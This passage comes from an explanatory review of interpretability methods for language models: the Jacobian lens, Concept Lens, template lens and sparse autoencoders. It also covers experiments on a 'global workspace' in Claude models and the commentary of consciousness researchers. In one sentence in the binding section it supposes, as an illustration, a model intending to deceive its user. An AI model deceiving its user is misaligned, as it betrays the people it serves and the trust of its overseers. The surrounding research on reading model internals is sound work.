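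These phrases are much easier to read than a list of fragments, but it is harder to tell how much of each phrase comes from the activation. The reward depends on the whole reconstruction, so a wrong word that barely changes a phrase's direction lowers the oracle's reward only slightly. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that freezing the reconstructor makes invented content less likely than in natural-language autoencoders, which train both models together. The phrases explained only 31% of the activations' variance after whitening, a rescaling that gives all directions equal variance.

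Computing time and money are another obstacle. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* estimates that preparing an oracle lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A template lens takes 20 to 30 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for a commercial language model to write the passages.

### Letting the model finish the word

The same paper introduces Concept Lens, a cheaper method that uses the J-lens's fragments as clues. For a question about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth. Concept Lens works in two stages:

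1. It gives the model the original prompt and a high-ranking token, such as "black", and has the model complete the concept. This produces candidates such as "black hole".
2. It puts each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations during that unrelated sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for the candidate. Concept Lens ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the original activation.

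The second stage is necessary because averaging the token vectors would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction. To test this stage, the researchers took 500 words that are normally single tokens, split each in two, and checked whether the derived direction was closest to the original word's J-lens vector. This was true in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for directions built from the fragments.

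They then tested the whole method on 2,400 prompts, each with a hidden intermediate several tokens long. The table shows how often the intermediate reached the top ten at any workspace layer. For the last two columns, they added the right answer to the candidates, so any miss came from the ranking.

| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Template lens | Concept Lens, answer supplied | Template lens, answer supplied |
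|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 19.9% | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 21.0% | 98.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 21.9% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 23.5% | 83.3% | 80.8% |

Concept Lens and the template lens fail mostly because the right phrase is not among their candidates. The template lens's list of 38,400 concepts contained only 25.7% of the intermediates. When both methods had the answer among their candidates, they ranked it almost equally well in the two largest models. Fitting Concept Lens with the R-lens, the J-lens variant with a modified backward pass, raised its average from 36.6% to 54.5%.

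Concept Lens takes only 0.1 A100-hours to prepare for Qwen3.6-27B if a J-lens already exists. The model also uses the prompt to propose candidates, so a phrase on the list may only be a sensible guess from the text. Evidence that the phrase matches the activation has to come from the ranking. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and changed only the activation, the top concept usually changed too, which suggests that the ranking depends on the activation.

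Phrases can express distinctions that single words would obscure. Llama-3.1-8B answered that Noor was the youngest in two versions of a puzzle about ages, although one version contained a contradiction. Concept Lens favoured "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the other. With the J-lens alone, a reader might have seen only the first token of "contradiction".

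### Which SAE features can the J-lens name?

An SAE avoids the tokenizer's limit altogether, so we might expect many of its features to have no good name in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying the J-lens to the directions of individual features. For a feature with direction $d$, the scores over the vocabulary are $s = W_U J_\ell d$. If a few tokens score far above the rest, the feature has a clear name in tokens. They measure this with lens-kurtosis:

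$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $\bar{s}$ is their average score. The fourth powers give extreme scores heavy weight. In a vocabulary of 100 tokens, if one token scores 1 and the rest score 0, $\kappa$ is about 95. If half the tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, $\kappa$ is −2. If the scores have a bell-shaped distribution, $\kappa$ is 0.

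One feature had the automated label "numeric constraints and ranges" and a $\kappa$ of 20.9, higher than that of about 99.9% of features. Its top tokens included "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish or Portuguese "lím". It fired on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model was not about to write "limit".

A feature that only makes the model write a particular next token also has a high $\kappa$. To exclude such features, Gurnee and colleagues dropped any feature whose top ten lens tokens included the actual next token in more than 10% of the places where it fired most strongly. The share of remaining features above the kurtosis threshold varied by layer and peaked at about 15%.

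Most of the other features seem to handle syntax and bookkeeping. One fired on the loop variable in code that counts down, another on the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third on section headers in academic papers. Their $\kappa$ values were between 0.3 and 0.5, and their top tokens were unrelated to the text that activated them. A model uses this kind of information, like a word's part of speech, but rarely needs to output it.

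The 15% depends on the cut-offs and probably on the dictionary, since SAEs of different sizes divide concepts differently. A feature can also mix content inside the J-space with content outside it. But 15% would have to be a large underestimate for the two methods to be describing mostly the same things.

Later layers seem to respond differently to the features that do overlap. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. Among SAE features, the 1% with the highest $\kappa$ produced the largest outputs, while the bottom half produced outputs little larger than those for random directions.

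Some of this is expected, because a direction that later layers don't use will tend to give a noisy readout and so a low $\kappa$. However, in the early workspace layers, the sharpest SAE features had an even larger effect than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may be closer to the model's own directions, since they don't have to match a single token. So each method probably misses some concepts that the other finds, even ones that are easy to name.

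Noroozi and colleagues tried to combine the Jacobian lens with SAEs by training an SAE on only the directions that the averaged Jacobian amplifies most. In Gemma-2-2B, they kept 1,536 of 2,304 dimensions. This improved classifiers trained directly on activations. Classifiers trained on the SAE's features improved only slightly when they could use very few features, and didn't seem to improve when they could use more.

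### What a list of words leaves out

A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" near the top doesn't indicate that the eight refers to the legs. Similarly, "deceive" and "user" could both rank high whether the model means to deceive its user or suspects the user of trying to deceive it. Information about which entity fills which role is called binding, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space contains it.

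Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on three open models. They wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted on whom and who came first in the sentence. They trained linear probes to identify a person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some probes used the whole activation, some used only its J-space component, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and others used what remained after removing that component.

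| What the probe could use | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace with 16 dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Probes recovered less about roles from the J-space component than from a random subspace. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the random subspace stays fixed while the selected J-lens vectors change from sentence to sentence, which may make a stable pattern harder to find. But more flexible probes didn't change the ranking. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the J-lens vectors most active on these sentences included "sentence", "noun" and "Passive", which reflect the grammar but don't show who did what.

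Probes on whole activations were highly accurate, but at the end of the sentence, probes trained on some pairs of people failed on a new pair. The models store enough information to recover the roles, but the experiment didn't find one general direction for "the person who acts".

When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at the person's own token, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%. The model still matched people to professional clues 92% of the time, and removing random directions caused almost no role-specific damage. It therefore seems to rely on something in the J-space to assign roles, even though the probes could barely read the roles there. The other two models showed no role-specific damage. Attempts to change the roles by steering are harder to interpret because the basic check on the editing method failed in all three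 models.

A word list also doesn't show whether the model is affirming or rejecting a concept. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Claude received an instruction about what to think about, then copied an unrelated sentence. A concept appeared in the readout about as often when Claude was told not to think about it as when the prompt merely mentioned it. So "orange" could appear because the prompt told Claude to think about oranges or because it told Claude not to.

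SAE readouts are lists too, so they can have the same problem. Suppose a model represents a blue square and a red circle at the same position. An SAE with separate features for colours and shapes would return "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", the same list as for a red square and a blue circle. An SAE with a feature for each combination, such as "blue square", could distinguish the two cases.

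Other methods can also lose relations between concepts. Gangloff built directions for mathematical concepts by averaging activations over texts about each one. The directions reflected how closely two concepts were related, but not which included the other (a field, for example, is a special kind of ring). A probe on the same models' activations could detect whether a mathematical object was an instance of a given structure, so the activations contained at least some of the missing information. The template lens also relies on averages over text, so it may lose such relations too.

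### Ambiguous words and uncertain labels

Even a complete word can be hard to interpret. If the readout is only a list of words, the reader has to use the surrounding text to decide whether "ring" refers to algebra or jewellery. Some readouts make no sense. Barez and colleagues list noisy early layers among the J-lens's limitations, and Gurnee and colleagues report that the top tokens are sometimes unintelligible even in workspace layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these readouts contain noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise.

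An SAE feature's label is a guess based on the passages where the feature fires, and the J-lens can partly check it. For the feature labeled "numeric constraints and ranges", the J-lens tokens agree with the passages, and the two together are more informative than either alone. The token "limit" by itself might suggest calculus or a speed limit, but the passages point to restrictions on a quantity. For the page-range feature, the J-lens tokens are unrelated to the text it fires on, so its label can only be based on the passages.

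## Can these methods tell deliberate reasoning from automatic processing?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and set it four kinds of task. Claude had to name the language, answer a question that depends on knowing it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changes language partway through. They then repeated each task after swapping the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

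| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (after a French sentence was inserted) | Yes | Yes |

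The last row is perhaps the most surprising. If the swap had made Claude treat the whole passage as French, the French sentence should no longer have stood out.

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when Claude had to name the language or reason from it, but it had little effect on the other two tasks. "Spanish" appeared among the top three tokens of the readout about equally often in all four tasks, so the readout alone could not have shown which tasks depended on the word.

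Gurnee and colleagues call a task flexible if the model's answer changes to match the swap, and automatic if the swap has no effect. The Hugging Face tutorial *J-Space* describes the model as having two routes from the same fact to an answer, and says the swap disrupts only one of them.

The Spanish passage itself may explain part of this result. Gurnee and colleagues describe the swap as covering the tokens of the question. If they left the passage unedited, Claude could still have picked up Spanish vocabulary and grammar from it through attention, which is all that a continuation needs. It could do this even if it normally also used the concept "Spanish". The experiment shows that continuing the passage doesn't require the J-lens vector at the edited positions, but it doesn't rule out that the vector contributes when it is intact.

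### A count that appears on request

In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 text with a fixed line width and had it continue the text, report the length of a line in characters, or give the first letter of that length written as a word. All three tasks require the model to know how many characters a line contains. Continuing the text requires this because the model has to break each line at about the same column.

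For one passage, Claude reported 46 characters. Numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and a swap that replaced each number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When Claude was asked for the number's first letter, numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never had to write one. The same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". When Claude only had to continue the text, it broke the line at roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout and the swap didn't move the line break. The pattern held across eleven passages.

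So the model can use a quantity without its name appearing in the readout, and the name appears when a question requires it. The readout is more informative here than it was for Spanish, because its contents change with the task. But the measure counts any two-digit number among the top three tokens, correct or not, so some of the increase may come from the model representing numbers in general. The swaps are better evidence that the model uses these numbers to answer the questions.

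The failed swap during line wrapping is weaker evidence than it looks. The readout contained no numbers, so the swap probably had little to exchange and would hardly have changed the activation. A stricter test would add the vector for a number in the sixties, at the strength it has when Claude is answering the question, and check whether the line break moves.

The same pattern held for properties of language. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When they instead asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the passage. Results were similar for verb tense and British spelling. Asked for the next word of a passage in British English, Claude correctly gave "colour", although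 the dialect's name appeared at few or no positions in the readout.

### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

These experiments do not show whether a question changes the model's whole representation of the text or only adds a label to it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. At the code's tokens, they measured the strength of "python" in the J-lens and the output of a linear probe that distinguishes real Python from other code. They had first removed the probe's component in the J-space.

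They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples in each category. Telling the model to imagine a property typically raised the J-lens measurement by several standard deviations but left the probe's reading within about one standard deviation of its normal value. Text that had the property moved the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations.

In the reverse case, a sentence that really was in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Claude can therefore represent either a property's label or the property in its usual form without the other.

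This is good evidence that the J-space holds something other than a summary of the text. The evidence that the instruction affects only the J-space is less clear. The researchers built the probe from real examples, so it measures whether the model recognizes the code as Python. If the model represents imagined Python along another direction outside the J-space, this probe would miss it.

### Naming a concept and avoiding it

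Psychologists sometimes test for conscious processing by asking people to avoid an answer. People can say a primed word without being aware of the prime, but deliberately saying something else seems to require awareness. Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test for Claude. One test sentence describes a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. Claude had to name either the country described or a different one.

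They used 63 items on which Claude did both tasks well, giving the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when the task was to name it and at most 15% when the task was to avoid it. They then removed the concept's J-lens vector from either the first workspace layers (38 to 54) or the last (75 to 92).

Removing "France" in the late layers made Claude less likely to output it under both instructions, as expected if those layers prepare the output. Removing it in the early layers hardly affected naming, but made Claude about five times as likely to output "France" when told to avoid it. Apparently Claude needs an early representation of the concept to suppress it. An edit of the same size using another concept from the same category increased these failures much less, so general damage doesn't explain the result. The failure rate was low before the edit, so many answers were still correct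 after the fivefold increase.

This result also makes it harder to divide tasks into automatic and flexible ones. In the Spanish experiment, naming the language clearly depended on the J-space. Here, naming the country depends on the J-lens vector in late layers but not in early ones. If independence from the vector makes a task automatic, then naming a country is automatic at layer 45 and flexible at layer 80. It would be more accurate to classify each step of a computation than whole tasks.

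### Fourteen tasks with the J-space suppressed

The experiments described so far changed one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They kept the vector for any token among the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply stop Claude from saying the word it was about to say.

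The heaviest version of the edit reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, Claude's predictions changed much less at most positions. Where they did change, the right word usually depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The edited model still wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

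The researchers then ran fourteen tasks:

| Task | What the model has to produce | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | One of the listed options | Little or none |
| Odd one out | One of the listed items | Little or none |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Words copied from the passage | Little or none |
| Sentiment | A label | Little or none |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | A label | Little or none |
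| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | An answer from memory | Large |
| Two-step questions | An answer from memory | Large |
| Analogies | A new word | Large |
| Decoding a Caesar cipher | New text | Large |
| Translation | New text | Large |
| Summaries | New text | Large |
| Sonnets | New text | Large |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K), answered directly | A number | Larger than with written steps |
| The same problems, with written steps | Working and a number | Much smaller than when answered directly |

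"Large" means that Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 running normally. "Little or none" held even under the heaviest version.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the first group as tasks that need only shallow classification, comparison or recall, and the second as tasks that need the model to build an abstract picture of the context and generate something from it. Going by the middle column, the groups also differ in the kind of answer required. In every task where performance held up, the answer was one of a few labels or was already in the prompt, while in every task where it fell sharply, the model had to produce its own words. The researchers exempted the words Claude was about to say from the edit, but not those it was preparing to say several tokens later. J-lens vectors promote those later words too, so the edit may have removed parts of the coming answer as well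 as the reasoning behind it.

The trivia result fits this second division better. A trivia question often needs only one fact. Gurnee and colleagues give one-step factual recall as an example of an automatic task, and Anthropic's summary of the study lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. But performance on TriviaQA fell sharply, while multiple-choice exam questions, many of which surely require more thought, were almost unaffected. Asking the same questions with and without answer options would help to separate the two explanations.

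The maths problems are the best evidence for the authors' interpretation, since Claude has to produce a number whether or not it writes out the steps. When it answers directly, it must hold the intermediate results in its activations, where the edit can remove them. When it writes out the steps, later positions can read each result from the text, so Claude has less need to hold it in its activations.

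The sparing rule probably adds to this protection. Suppose a problem requires the model to compute 21 and then double it. If Claude writes out the steps, "21" is a likely next token just before Claude writes it, so the edit leaves its vector alone. If Claude answers directly, "21" is never a likely next token, so the edit can remove its vector. Part of the difference between the two conditions may therefore come from the choice of which vectors to remove.

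The pattern may also depend on the model, since *JLence* did not reproduce it on four smaller open models. Model size or the way *JLence* chose the directions could explain the difference. Until someone tests these explanations separately, the fourteen-task result is best treated as a finding about Sonnet 4.5.

### The theory behind the word "workspace"

The distinction between automatic and flexible processing comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain conscious access in humans. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) describes the version he developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache. In this version, many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel on tasks such as recognising faces or tracking spatial orientation. At any moment, a single coalition of them sends its output to a shared workspace with limited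 capacity. The workspace broadcasts that output to all the other processors, which makes the information available for report. Nearly any chain of processing that has become automatic can run without entering the workspace, and so without consciousness.

The theory predicts that a concept in the workspace is available for many purposes, while well-practised uses of the same information don't need the workspace. The Spanish and line-length experiments test this directly. The theory also predicts that the workspace has limited capacity and broadcasts its contents widely, and Gurnee and colleagues looked for both.

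In a test of capacity, Claude copied a sentence while thinking about two other things. Thinking about citrus fruits and farm animals caused little interference. When words from one topic were in the readout, words from the other were there 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control. Thinking about citrus fruits while evaluating $3^2 - 2$ caused more interference. When one was in the readout, the other was there only 9% of the time, against 29% in the control. The answer to the calculation reached the top five somewhere in the copied text in 95% of trials when it was the only extra task, and in 72% when Claude also had to think about fruit. People show a similar but stronger effect when they do two demanding things at once.

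To test for broadcast, the researchers looked for attention heads, the separate units within each attention step, that carry J-lens vectors between positions especially strongly and faithfully. When they switched off the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers, Claude's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower it. In ordinary text, switching off the top heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These heads seem to matter a good deal for reporting but very little for routine prediction, as the theory predicts.

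Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has every feature global workspace theory describes. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors that compete for access to the workspace. Information moves forward through its layers once per token, whereas the brain sustains a thought through loops of activity. Entry into the brain's workspace is also sudden and all-or-nothing, which is called ignition. Claude's abrupt switch between two countries at about layer 38 looks similar, but Gurnee and colleagues are unsure whether it reflects the same kind of competition.

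They also take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Their claims are about access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness, which means that being in a state feels like something, is a separate matter, and philosophers disagree about how the two are related.

When researchers removed the most active J-lens vectors in the early workspace layers, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 described their own stream of consciousness in a more detached and mechanical way. Other edits of the same size had little effect. The models' descriptions of other people also became flatter, including one of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to help the models write about experience in general. A novelist's notes can help with that too, though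 notes have no experiences, so this result isn't evidence either way about whether the models have any.

### Replies from consciousness researchers

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, two of the main developers of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. In their view, being conscious of something is simply having it in the workspace, so a machine could in principle qualify. They look for global availability, which they think the J-space has, and self-monitoring, for which they see preliminary signs.

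One of those signs is a reaction to failure. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about something while copying a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the readout anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%. In the same model before it was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. These results don't establish that Claude notices its own failure, because the instruction itself may activate these words, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't ruled out.

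Dehaene and Naccache also point out several differences from the brain. Human working memory holds about three or four items, far fewer than the 25 J-lens vectors typically active, though they accept that many of those vectors describe a single idea. They expect the brain to use dedicated cells with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that handle everything else. Claude also has no activity that continues when there is nothing to process.

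A useful new test for automatic processing is based on conditioning experiments. People can learn to associate a tone with a puff of air without being aware of the connection if the two overlap, but learning seems to require awareness if there is a gap of a second or two between them. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, suggested an equivalent for Claude, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

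Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, the other consciousness researchers in the collection, are more cautious. They consider the study the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but they remain very uncertain whether these models are phenomenally conscious. They also have doubts about parts of the case for a workspace, even in the functional sense.

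Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, is openly sceptical in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026). He argues that a company can profit from AI systems that seem conscious, because they attract talented staff and encourage customers to form attachments, even if the people making the claims are sincere. This is a reason to want independent replications, but it doesn't count against any particular experiment. The swaps would be just as informative about Claude's computations if nobody had mentioned consciousness.

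### What is a finding and what is a definition?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined operationally as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, though they acknowledge that this only partly matches the human sense of the word. Under this definition, no experiment could show that the J-lens had missed some deliberate reasoning. For example, if Claude solved a difficult logic puzzle just as well with its J-space suppressed, we would have to call the process automatic, even though Claude might have reasoned deliberately outside the J-space.

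Even without the definition, it is a substantial finding that the same edit to a concept changed some uses of it and left others alone. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" could instead have made Claude continue in French, or made every task fail. The researchers also used global workspace theory to predict which tasks would change, and the prediction was right in the Spanish and line-length experiments.

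How impressive this result is depends on whether the tasks were clearly automatic or deliberate beforehand. Continuing a text is about as automatic as anything a language model does, and naming an author is a reasonable example of flexible use. Detecting a change of language is harder to classify. Most people would probably call it a deliberate judgement, but Gurnee and colleagues use a different criterion and count it as automatic because the model doesn't need the name of the language to answer. They say they chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear, and that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

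To avoid the circularity, researchers need a way to classify tasks that doesn't involve the J-lens. The gap test is a good start, because experiments on people and animals had already linked the longer gap to awareness. Researchers could also measure how much better the unedited model does on each task when it can write out its reasoning. A large improvement presumably means the task involves steps that are hard to do without writing them down. Researchers could rank a large set of tasks by this improvement and then check whether suppressing the J-space does the most damage to those at the top. Translation would be an interesting case, because it suffered badly in the fourteen-task experiment although a good translator often does it with little deliberate effort.

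A sharp division between deliberate reasoning and automatic processing seems unlikely. *J-Space* describes the selectivity of its edits as substantial but not absolute, and reports that stronger edits, or edits in later layers, can also make the text less coherent.

### Automatic, or missing from the vocabulary?

When a swap fails, the model may be processing the concept automatically, or it may be reasoning with it in a form that the J-lens vector doesn't match. Small numbers are the clearest example, since none of the earlier swaps between number words worked. Under the operational definition, Claude's arithmetic with small numbers would count as automatic, even if the swaps failed because the vectors for number words don't match the directions Claude uses for the numbers.

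The Spanish and line-length experiments are less affected by this problem because each includes a task on which the same vectors work. Swapping the vector for "Spanish" changes the author Claude names, so the vector must match something Claude uses, and a bad vector alone can't explain why the swap leaves the continuation unchanged. The number-word test had no such control. If swapping "three" for "five" had changed Claude's report of a number but not a calculation with it, we would have more reason to call the calculation automatic.

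For concepts without a working J-lens vector, researchers could find a direction another way, such as by averaging activations over many prompts that involve the number three and subtracting the average for five. They could then test that direction on several tasks. If it changed Claude's reports, sums and comparisons, the number would be widely available to the model and the J-lens would have missed it. If it changed only one kind of calculation, the model would probably be using a separate, specialised representation. Testing the direction only on a sum would not be enough, because an effect there would be expected in either case.

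### What the logit lens and sparse autoencoders could add

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on finding and swapping hidden intermediates, but they didn't repeat the Spanish, line-length, Python or avoidance experiments with the other two lenses. They used SAE features to study which directions lie in the J-space, not to test whether a task is automatic.

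Any of these experiments could be run with the logit lens by swapping the unembedding directions for "Spanish" and "French" instead of the J-lens vectors. The result would probably be similar in the later workspace layers, where the two lenses largely agree. Confirming this would show that the division between tasks doesn't depend on averaging Jacobians. The logit lens would be much less useful for the avoidance test, which requires editing early workspace layers, where the two lenses' directions differ most.

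An SAE could find the representation that an automatic task uses, which neither lens can do. This would be more convincing than the existing evidence for automatic processing, which is nearly all negative: changing a J-lens vector leaves the behaviour the same. If some SAE features track the length of a line, researchers could alter them and see whether the line break moves while the reported count stays at 46. If it did, this would complement the existing result, in which the reported count changes but the line break doesn't. Together they would show that the model has separable routes for reporting the count and placing the line break, whereas the existing result alone leaves the second unexplained.

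The same approach would work for the Spanish passage. Researchers could look for features that fire on Spanish text, sort them by whether the J-lens gives them a clear name, and replace each group with its French counterpart. If there are two routes, replacing the nameable features should change the author, and replacing the others should change the language of the continuation. Sorting alone wouldn't show whether there are two routes, because it only shows which features are close to words. The SAE may also have split or absorbed some of the relevant features, so a failed replacement would again be hard to interpret. A successful one would directly identify part of the automatic route.

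## Where is the Jacobian readout only approximate?

When a swap along a J-lens vector fails, the vector may be wrong. The Jacobian lens replaces the remaining layers with one fixed matrix of derivatives, averaged over many contexts. The derivatives only approximate what those layers do, averaging them introduces further error, and breaking an activation down into J-lens vectors adds more.

### Small changes and whole activations

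A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. Suppose a later layer adds 1 to the score of "spider" whenever the concept's strength is above 0.5. The derivative is zero at strengths of 0 and 0.9, because a slightly different strength wouldn't change the score. The lens therefore leaves out the full point that this layer adds at 0.9. Real layers are smoother, but a steep enough curve causes nearly the same error.

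Derivatives can also count an effect twice. Many models multiply two quantities that they compute from the same activation. If these are 3 and 2, their product is 6. The product's derivative with respect to each quantity is the other quantity, so multiplying each quantity by its derivative and adding the results gives $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$.

The R-lens, the variant with a modified backward pass, halves the derivatives of such products, which gives the correct 6. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, it also treats the normalisation's scaling factor and the sigmoid inside the activation function as constants, much as Golden's detached Jacobian does. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) introduced the method in *R-lens* and report that it does substantially better than the J-lens on several kinds of test, with a lead that grows with model size. The lead might grow because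 the J-lens's errors accumulate over more layers, but large models also differ from small ones in other ways.

### What averaging removes

Suppose one direction represents "this statement is negated". In some prompts it raises the score of "false" and lowers that of "true", and in others it does the reverse. If the two cases are equally common, its average effect on each word is zero, so the lens would show neither word, even though the direction determines the answer on every prompt. The lens might still show "not" if the direction consistently makes that word more likely.

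Averaging also makes rare uses nearly disappear. This keeps the lens from reading "spider" as "eight", but averaging shrinks every rare effect, including ones a researcher would want to see.

A few extreme prompts can have the opposite effect. If an entry of the Jacobian is 0.1 on 999 prompts and 500 on one, the mean is about 0.6. The median is still 0.1, but it misses effects that occur on fewer than half the prompts. If an entry is 1 on 400 prompts out of 1,000 and zero on the rest, the median is zero. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that some Jacobians are extreme enough for the choice between mean and median to matter in principle. They tried medians, which changed little on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and also considered leaving out prompts with unusually large Jacobians. Outliers therefore don't seem to be a serious problem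 for a lens fitted on 1,000 sequences, though they could matter more for one fitted on 10 or 25.

The average Jacobian may also not match the Jacobian for any actual prompt. If one prompt's Jacobian passes on only the first coordinate and another's passes on only the second, their average passes on both at half strength. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, from October 2026, compared average and individual Jacobians in four open models and found that the average could differ greatly from the individual ones. So it isn't obvious why the average should be informative, and two mathematical analyses from 2026 give different explanations.

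### Is the average a line of best fit?

In August, Yan and colleagues related the J-lens to ordinary linear regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average final vector at the current and later positions, given a middle-layer activation $h$. The slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$ is

$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h),\, h)\;\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If activations have a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ exactly, which makes the J-lens the best linear predictor of what the model will go on to represent. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which also links the template lens to the J-lens.

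Two errors remain. No straight line can follow a curve, so even $W^*$ leaves some of $f(h)$ unexplained. And if activations aren't Gaussian, the average Jacobian differs from $W^*$ by

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h)\right) r(h)^\top\right]$$

where $r(h)$ measures how far the distribution of activations departs from a Gaussian near $h$. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors were larger at early layers and shrank towards the output. They suggest that this explains why the lens reads early layers so badly.

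*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects to the Gaussian assumption because real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Nanda's explanation of why the J-lens doesn't skip ahead to the answer suggests that the departure from the best linear fit, $W^*$, which Yan and colleagues treat as an error, may be what keeps the answer out of the readout. In the earlier example of a model looking up how many legs a spider has, the average derivative was 0.001, while the slope of the fitted line was about 0.44. The two would have been equal if the strength of "spider" had a Gaussian distribution, but it was 0.9 in one context out of a thousand and 0 in the others. A J-lens that matched the best linear fit more closely could therefore be worse at showing intermediates.

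Their proposed correction is the filter described earlier, which keeps only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians. They scored each lens by counting the combinations of layer and position where an intermediate reached the top ten. Averaged over Anthropic's six prompt sets, the count rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they kept the top 20% of pairs, but fell to 16.5 when they kept only the top 1%. On multi-step facts, the 20% filter made almost no difference (16.4 against 16.6). They tested only Qwen3-8B and describe the work as unfinished. Their filter keeps the largest Jacobians, while the outlier filters that Gurnee and colleagues considered remove the largest. These approaches don't contradict each other, because one compares pairs of positions and the other compares whole prompts, but a Jacobian's size alone is evidently not a reliable sign of signal or noise.

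### Which directions survive the average?

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* does without the Gaussian assumption. It takes a direction $v$ of length 1 and asks how large its effect remains after averaging:

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

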